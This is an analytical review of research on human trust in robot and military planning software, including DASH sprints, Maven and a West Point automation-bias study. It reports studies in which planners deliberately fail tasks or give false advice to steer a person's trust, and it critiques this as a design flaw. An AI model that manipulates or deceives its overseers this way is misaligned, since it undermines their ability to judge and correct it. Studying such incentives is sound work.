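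Trust matters more for some objects than others because their rewards differ. Letting the robot take the glass is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 75%, where the expected gain (3 × 0.75) equals the expected loss (9 × 0.25). Failing with a bottle carries no penalty, so even a distrustful person has little reason to step in.

#### Giving up points now to gain more later

The planner may therefore start with an object worth less. Suppose a person would let the robot take the glass 40% of the time at the start, but 70% of the time after watching it move three bottles safely. This example leaves out the can and assumes that the robot never fails and the person never stops it from taking a bottle. Starting with the glass earns 1.2 points on average at the first step, compared with 1 point for a bottle. But the average total is 4.2 points (1.2 + 3) when the glass comes first and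 5.1 points (3 + 2.1) when it comes last.

Chen and colleagues used the answers of 222 people who watched videos of the robot to estimate how trust changes. They then compared their planner with one that ignored trust and began with the glass. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass with the trust-based planner. In an experiment with a real robot and 20 people, nobody intervened on the can, and interventions on the glass were 71% lower. Teams with the trust-based planner scored significantly more points in both experiments.

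This is good evidence that task order affects whether people intervene, but weaker evidence for the value of estimating each person's trust, because a fixed rule to start with the safest objects might have done as well. Average trust also did not differ significantly between the two groups. The robot never failed in these experiments, so every intervention was a mistake and more trust could do no harm.

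*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies the same idea to a robot that moves through a shared workspace. The evidence about trust in this later model includes whether the person takes over and how well the robot handles incidents.

#### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues also computed what their planner would do if the robot dropped the glass 90% of the time and could fail deliberately with any object. The robot reached for the can first to see whether the person would intervene. If the person did not, it deliberately failed with the bottles to make the person more likely to take the glass. In simulation, this policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one designed to maximize trust.

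The result shows that maximising trust can reduce performance, but not that the person ends up with calibrated trust. The robot can move bottles well, and its deliberate failures teach the person that it can't. Like Clare's model, this one represents trust as a single number, so it cannot lower trust for the glass alone. The arm also could not speak, whereas a machine planner at a headquarters could tell the officer which part of a schedule is likely to fail.

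### When manipulation pays

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) studied how a planner's advice depends on what it assumes distrustful people will do. In the simulation, a robot scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear before entering each one. The probability that the person follows the advice equals the person's trust. The study compared a disuse model, in which people who do not follow the advice use their own judgement, with a reverse psychology model, in which they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

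An example shows why the second assumption rewards false advice. The researchers combine injury and lost time into one cost. When there is a threat, this comes to 61 if the person wears the gear and 110 if not. Suppose that the robot is certain of a threat and the person's trust is 0.2. Under reverse psychology, the expected costs are:

advice to wear the gear: 0.2 × 61 + 0.8 × 110 = 100.2

advice not to wear it: 0.8 × 61 + 0.2 × 110 = 70.8

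The false advice saves 29.4 points. When it proves wrong, the person trusts the robot even less and becomes even more likely to do the opposite next time, so the planner gains from keeping a distrustful person distrustful. False advice has no such benefit under disuse, because the 80% of people who ignore the robot do the same thing whatever it recommends, and the other 20% are better off with good advice.

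Guo and colleagues tried to correct this with a trust-seeking reward, which adds a bonus whenever the robot's recommendation turns out to be right:

reward = mission reward + bonus

The bonus shrinks from about 30 points at the first site to 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the fifteenth. If the planner in the example considered only the current site, the bonus would just outweigh the 29.4 points gained by false advice at the first site, but not at the second. But the planner also looks ahead, so early bonuses can lead it towards high trust, which then makes honest advice more useful.

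The table shows average results when the person's trust starts at 0.33 and the robot's sensors are accurate. Mission scores leave out the bonus and are negative because they count penalties, so a score closer to zero is better.

| What the planner assumes | What the person does | Mission score without bonus | Mission score with bonus | Final trust without bonus | Final trust with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
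| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768 | −833 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | −809 | −763 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | −878 | −877 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Disuse | Disuse | −711 | −713 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

If people do the opposite, manipulation improves the mission score, and the bonus reduces manipulation but lowers the score by 65 points. If people use their own judgement, a planner built on the assumption that they do the opposite performs badly, and the bonus recovers about half of the loss. When trust starts at 0.67, the bonus barely lowers the score.

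The bonus reduces manipulation but does not rule it out. Final trust reaches only 0.35 with the bonus, compared with 0.48 for a planner that never had a reason to mislead. A designer who wants honest advice could forbid the planner from recommending anything it calculates is worse for the person. That rule would be easier to check than a bonus that has to outweigh every possible gain from deception.

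These results come entirely from simulation, and reverse psychology may be rare among military planners, since a schedule for four vehicles has no obvious opposite the way a recommendation about gear does. Manipulation can occur without reverse psychology, however. In the model behind the robot arm that dropped bottles on purpose, people simply intervened more when their trust was low. Any planner that benefits from a particular level of trust, and can change trust by misleading someone, may have an incentive to do so.

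### Several people and several robots

Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, asked whether taking trust into account improves the division of work in larger teams. They simulated search and rescue with four models of trust, including OPTIMo and the model by Guo and Yang, and with a planner that ignored trust. Their own model, much like Clare's, raises trust in a robot when the robot does better than expected and lowers it when the robot does worse. It then averages trust in each robot across everyone on the team and gives harder tasks to robots with higher averages.

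The differences were small. In teams of two people and two robots, the planner without trust tied for the best success rate, at 35%. With five of each, the rates ranged from 60% to 63%, with the planner without trust at 60%. With ten of each, the new model and Guo and Yang's tied for first at 82%. The new model was also the fastest in the largest teams, but by only 0.15 seconds, in tasks that took about 49 seconds and varied by 9 or 10 seconds from run to run.

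Obi and colleagues suggest that trust becomes more useful as teams grow, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of team size from that of terrain, because the small teams worked on flat ground, the medium ones on rough ground and the large ones among obstacles. Averaging team members' trust may also discard useful information. If South's officer has seen a robot fail in fog and nine colleagues have used it only in clear weather, the average will hide the only opinion based on experience in fog when the team has to plan for a foggy day.

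### Enough trust for the task

Planners that build trust need a criterion for when to stop. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task at hand instead of trying to repair every loss. The trust a team needs can change with the task, even when nobody has made a mistake. For example, a team needs less trust in a robot mapping an empty building than in a drone flying near civilians.

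When trust is too low, a team can raise it, for example by explaining an error or letting people watch the robot succeed. A warning about the robot's limits can reduce trust that is too high. The team can also leave trust unchanged and give a person more control, so that less trust is needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that South's officer trusts the machine planner at 0.7. Searching open water requires 0.6, so the planner can assign those tasks itself. Sending a vehicle into a crowded harbour requires 0.9, so the planner proposes the task and waits for the officer's approval.

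Webb and Hunt propose that each robot model both its trust in its teammates and their trust in it. A planner using both models might reassign a vehicle's tasks when the vehicle's trust score drops, and ask for approval more often after an officer overrides it several times in a row.

The proposal is a framework, and its measures of trust need more research. In an earlier experiment with 22 people, Webb, Hunt and colleagues found that changes in trust correlated with how closely people moved in step with the robot they used most. A scheduling program doesn't move, so it would have to infer trust from signs such as overrides and closer monitoring, which can also reflect orders or habit.

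Setting a target of sufficient trust removes a planner's incentive to keep increasing trust, but the planner could still reach the target by misleading people. Handing control back to a person also takes that person's time, and a busy officer may approve the returned decisions without reading them.

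## Trust in planning tools used by military staffs

Military staffs now use machine planners in exercises and real operations. Since 2025, armed forces have published many figures on how fast these tools work and some on how good their plans are, but hardly any on how much people trust the tools. Two older projects paid more attention to trust.

### Two earlier systems

In 2004 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency began COMPOEX (Conflict Modeling, Planning, and Outcomes Exploration). Its software helped soldiers, diplomats and aid officials jointly plan interventions such as rebuilding a country after a war. Planners entered actions, for example funding reconstruction in a friendly area while pressuring a militia, and a simulation estimated their effects on the country's politics, economy and security.

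*An Experimental Evaluation of Computational Techniques for Planning and Assessment* (Kott, Hansberger and colleagues, 2015) describes four experiments with the software. The last took place in October 2007. Its 25 participants, who had military or civilian agency experience, spent a week learning to use the software and a second week planning for an operation then under way. Three teams planned reconstruction, governance and security separately, then merged their work into one plan of 200 to 400 actions. They ran simulations to remove duplicate actions and to find actions by one team that would undermine another's. Experts had disagreed about what caused the conflict, so the planners tested the plan against two models, one for each explanation.

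Kott and colleagues conclude that the tools produced plans faster and in more depth than traditional methods. The planners' trust ratings nevertheless clustered near the middle of the scale. The planners seem more likely to have seen too little of the tools to judge them than to have seen them succeed and fail about equally often. They had known the software for two weeks, and nobody carried out their plan, so they could not compare the simulation's predictions with events.

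In *User Trust in New Battle Management Technology*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues (2018) studied distributed teams that used a British battle management system to plan and fight land battles. The researchers mapped the information the teams relied on. They found that the system gave users false information at several points during both planning and execution, and users lost trust in it.

The system's errors justified some of the users' distrust, so it was not necessarily under-trust. Salmon and colleagues see accurate information as the key to greater trust. Persuading users to trust the system without correcting its errors would have made matters worse.

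### The US Air Force's planning sprints

The largest recent set of trials is the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint in Las Vegas, software developers watch battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and write a tool for one part of their job. The developers revise the tool as the battle managers try it. In May 2026 the Air Force also ran a larger version, MASH, which combined several tools.

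| Trial | What the software did | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Recommended what action to take, such as an attack or a rescue | Decisions seven times faster | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Chose weapons for a target | 10 options in about 8 seconds, compared with 3 in 16 minutes | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generated full courses of action | Under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |
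| MASH, May 2026 | Did all three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one officer's account | No figures |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommended actions and generated courses of action | No figures | No figures |

#### Faster options and subtle errors

AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* reports that in the first sprint, US and Canadian crews fought one scenario unaided and then similar ones with the new tools. Practice may have helped them in the later scenarios, but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in speed.

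Published figures for the speed gain in DASH 2 differ. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a figure of about 400 times, obtained by dividing the time by the number of options.

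The number of options matters more for trust. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent an hour reviewing one tool's solutions would have about 0.6 seconds for each. Nobody can check plans at that rate, so the officer has to rely on the software's ranking. An overall error rate does not show whether the top-ranked options are sound.

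Some of the options the software proposed were unsound. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, a single correction to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that the software proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. Such a plan looks normal, and only someone who knows both the weapon and the forecast will reject it.

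#### The coalition trial

DASH 3 brought together operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, along with tools from six companies and one military team. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human planners.

This compares the best of several tools with people's typical performance. In *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund gave Breaking Defense further reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' usual training, such as protecting a disabled ship, and put them under time pressure. People and machines received about 20 pages of background documents, which people tended to forget. The best tool's developers had also reformatted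 all the documents so their software could read them. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

The trial also left out much of what had caused trouble in DASH 2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed. The 97% figure is therefore little reassurance about plans that depend on the forecast.

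The figures describe the software and the people separately, but a commander needs to know how good the plans are after an officer has checked the software's work. Suppose an officer reviews 100 plans from the tool that produces valid plans 97% of the time. Using invented numbers for the checking, the officer wrongly rejects 10 of the 97 good plans and catches 1 of the 3 bad ones, then replaces all 11 with plans that are valid 48% of the time. About 92 of the final plans are valid, compared with 97 if the officer had accepted them all.

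If only 70 of the 100 plans are good, and the officer again rejects 10 good ones but catches 20 of the 30 bad ones, checking helps. With replacements of the same quality as before, about 74 of the final plans are valid. Whether more trust would improve the result depends on how well the officer spots errors and how good the officer's own plans are. The Air Force's accounts of DASH do not include data on how often operators accepted, changed or rejected a recommendation.

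#### What the sprints reveal about trust

The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on performance, workload and teamwork during DASH 2, but the official account reports no result for trust, and none of the other accounts gives a trust score. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that the software often gave reasons for its rankings, which made battle managers more confident. That confidence is useful only if the reasons also help people recognise a bad ranking. For example, a list of reasons that omits the weather could make an infrared weapon look like a better choice than it is.

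Henley writes that trust rose steadily during DASH 3, but the evidence consists of participants' remarks. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was initially sceptical, said her trust grew because some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" that made a good starting point. Her view seems well calibrated because it separates a useful draft from a finished plan, but it is one opinion in an article by the Air Force's own public affairs staff. People who start from a flawed plan may also correct it too little, as happened with the truck routes.

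The Royal Australian Air Force has summarised a coalition trial that cut battle planning from minutes to seconds while "building trust". The summary does not name the trial, but the description fits DASH 3. The summary gives no measurements, so it is not separate evidence that trust increased.

#### Joining the tools together

In MASH, one program recommended what to do about a target, a second chose the weapons, and a third built the rest of the course of action around those weapons. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes software that let tools from different companies exchange data behind a single interface, which looked the same whichever tools were running.

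Linking three companies' planning programs through a common display makes them easier to use but makes faults harder to locate. If each program gets its step right 90% of the time, and errors are independent and never cancel out, the whole chain is right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). An officer who sees a poor course of action on the display cannot easily tell which program caused it, and may lose trust in all three.

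Airmen and members of the Space Force tested the tools' logic and reported its limitations to developers who sat behind them. This is a good way to learn where a tool fails, and those who took part may trust it more appropriately than later users who did not. Captain Adam Sochia said that one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could complete five or six in the same time. This gain is hard to attribute to the tool alone, because during that week the operators had practised and the developers had adapted the tool to their requests. In July 2026, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was continuing and that early trends showed faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

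A Space Force officer led the crew in the July 2026 sprint. According to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, the task was to build modular tools that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. In *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, Edwards (2026) reports that workload data supported the organisers' view that air and space operators face the same difficulties in making decisions. Workload is worth measuring, but a tool can reduce it either because it does the work well or because people have stopped checking its output.

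Henley adds in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that operators and developers immediately saw measurements of each run, with and without the new tools. This feedback could help operators calibrate their trust if it covers the quality of the plans. If it mainly shows time saved, it may act more like the favourable comments that raised trust in the laboratory without improving the search.

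Ohlund wants future sprints to pose ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer, which will make trust harder to measure. Judges can mark a plan invalid if an aircraft lacks the fuel to complete it, but experienced officers may disagree about whether a risk is worth taking. Without an agreed standard for judging the plan, researchers cannot easily tell whether someone trusted it too much.

### A brigade that chose its tasks

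Military staffs can trust a tool much more for some planning tasks than for others. A brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division took large language models (programs that generate text from patterns in their training data) to a major exercise in Louisiana in April 2026. Its staff had trained the models on military doctrine and given each section its own assistant. The commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told Breaking Defense that the brigade used the models to analyse missions and write orders but not to develop courses of action, because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" (*Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, 2026).

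The brigade could send its battalions a warning order, which gives early notice of a mission, within half an hour of receiving orders from the division. The battalions had their orders 72 hours before one defensive battle and used the time to rehearse and build more obstacles, and the defence held. This is a commander's account of one exercise with no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the software contributed.

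Bell's judgement is compatible with the DASH results. The DASH developers built tools for specific planning functions, including some that calculated routes, fuel and timing, whereas Bell was speaking of language models trained on doctrine. But the brigade's decision produced no new evidence about whether its models would have planned badly. A tool that a staff excludes from a task cannot improve its reputation there, just as the capable node cannot when it gets no work. Bell did think AI could test courses of action that people had written, which would be a low-risk way to gather such evidence.

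The brigade relied more heavily on AI to process intelligence reports. Over ten days, its intelligence section received more than 25,000 short reports from drones and other sources, and AI processed all of them. That is over 100 an hour, day and night, too many for a small staff to read closely. If the software had misclassified an important report as routine, the planners might never have known, whereas an officer can see a bad course of action and reject it.

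The Modern War Institute at West Point describes a similar division of labour in another staff. The lead planner talked through a complex defence in front of a map for 20 minutes, while intelligence and fire support officers added details. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft brigade order. The officers already knew the plan, so they could compare the draft with what they had meant, which is much easier than checking a plan that the machine devised.

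### Thunderforge and Maven

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit runs Thunderforge, a project to bring AI agents (programs that carry out several steps on their own) into planning at US military headquarters. In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an e-book, the contractor Scale AI claims that AI agents can cut planning time by 36% and promises results from Thunderforge at the Pacific and European commands. The advertisement cites no independent test and does not state the number of planners or the method they used before. It also does not cover trust or the quality of the plans.

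The Maven Smart System is much more widely used. It combines data from many sensors, helps staffs identify targets and passes the results to commanders. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. It also cites reports that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, and that commanders received information in minutes that had once taken hours or days.

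NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025 and declared it fully operational in August 2026. The declaration means that the system is ready for use, but staffs in different countries may still trust it to different degrees or check it in different ways. Such differences could matter when one headquarters acts on a target that another has approved. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, there are also far fewer people who could notice a mistake.

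The US Air Force expects to depend on agents too. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to be comfortable with them. Permissions matter because an agent that can only read a schedule needs less trust than one that can change it. But comfort is a poor target, since people can be comfortable with an agent whose mistakes they have not noticed.

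### Wrong advice at West Point

Kahn and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that directly test how people with military training respond to wrong advice from AI. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point completed an online survey in which they identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger, had some university education, and had taken the same survey in 2022.

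Participants practised on five aircraft, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more from the shape of the wings and tail. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The advice was right half the time. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets showed about half as much automation bias as the public. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right, where this error was impossible. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for factors such as age, practice scores and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2%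 for the public.

#### The puzzling result for good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public did so in 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were more inclined to dismiss good advice than to follow bad advice.

The number of trials casts doubt on this. The paper describes counting trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. With two possible answers and advice that is right half the time, the AI should contradict the first answer in about half of the trials with AI advice. The cadets had about 524 easy trials with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9), so about 262 should have qualified, but the paper reports 516.

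The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. If so, the 44% figure is far too high, and the experiment provides little evidence about under-trust. The finding on wrong advice is more reliable, because a cadet who switched to the AI's wrong answer must have disagreed with it at first.

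#### Trust or skill?

The cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they were better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but a score based on five aircraft is a rough measure of skill.

General trust in AI does not explain the difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59, and participants' attitudes to AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. The survey measured how much participants relied on the adviser they used, but not how much they trusted it.

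Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. Neither factor had a significant effect on the public. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the adviser described as tested was right no more often than the other. The result shows that cadets pay attention to claims about testing, which helps them only when the claims are true.

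Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI made its cadets less prone to automation bias, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Attendance at West Point was not randomly assigned, and exposure to AI grew greatly in the three years between the surveys. The cadets were also students with no command experience, working alone on a task that takes seconds. A staff officer reviewing a course of action has more time, but usually has no picture guide to check the answer against.

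### Errors in both directions

The British inquiry into the Patriot shootdown of a Tornado in 2003 found that Patriot crews had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had held fire a little longer, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft. The crew's reliance on the computer came partly from their army's training. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an organisation's procedures instruct staff to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault rather than a biased operator.

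In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry found that data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending as if to attack. The inquiry attributed much of this error to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. People can therefore ignore correct information from a machine without having decided to distrust it. Kahn and colleagues go further, writing that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this, but the inquiry does not support that claim.

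The evidence that over-trust led to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is much weaker. Central Command reportedly used Maven during the war, but this does not establish that software selected the school or that anyone relied on a machine's recommendation to attack it. Investigators would have to know what the system displayed, what the staff checked and why they approved the target before attributing the strike to over-trust.

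### What should change?

The defence scholar Michael Mayer emphasises calibrating individual users' trust. The argument for this is that somebody has to accept or reject each recommendation, often quickly. The cadets' attention to testing suggests that people can use information about a system's reliability, and the subtle errors in DASH 2 show why they also need to know their subject. Training can give them both, and could include flawed plans so that officers practise finding the faults they are likely to meet.

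Training is a weak remedy when the individual has little control. An officer with three minutes to review 300 options cannot check them all, even if the officer's trust is well calibrated. The Patriot crews' training encouraged them to trust the system.

The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, favours changing headquarters and military careers. A headquarters could limit how many options an officer receives, set aside time to check them and record which recommendations later proved wrong. Longer postings would give people time to learn a planning tool's weaknesses, and promotion boards could reward an officer who delayed a plan for good reason. These changes address causes that training does not.

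Organisations change more slowly than software. DASH developers rewrite their tools within two weeks, so a procedure built around one version may be wrong for the next. No experiment has yet shown that reorganising a headquarters makes its staff rely on machine planners more appropriately. An organisation can also write the wrong level of trust into its rules, where it is harder to correct than one officer's opinion.

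A more basic objection is that fast machine planning erodes the judgement both remedies depend on. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, warn that people could end up merely supervising AI outputs they do not understand well enough to change. They describe two briefings that now guard against misunderstanding. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission, what could go wrong and what else they need.

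These briefings also build trust between people. A commander who hears a subordinate explain the risks has grounds for trusting that officer's judgement, and the subordinate can ask about anything unclear. Madison and colleagues cite the Battle of Nasiriyah in 2003 as an example of what can happen without such briefings. Units relied on radio instead of meeting face to face, and in the confusion an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit. If a machine writes the plan, an officer could present it fluently without having worked through its risks, and the commander would then have little basis for trusting that officer's judgement.

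Bell's brigade is the best reply to this objection. Its staff developed the courses of action themselves and spent the time AI saved on war gaming, while the battalions rehearsed. Here, faster paperwork left more time for judgement. The benefit depends on how a headquarters uses the time, and a commander under pressure may demand more plans instead.

A commander can change the back briefing slightly to find out whether an officer understands the plan or has only read the machine's summary. Besides presenting the plan, the officer would have to name the assumption most likely to fail, explain how the force would notice the failure, and describe what it would do next. An officer who has only read the summary will struggle to answer, regardless of how they rate their trust in the planning tool.
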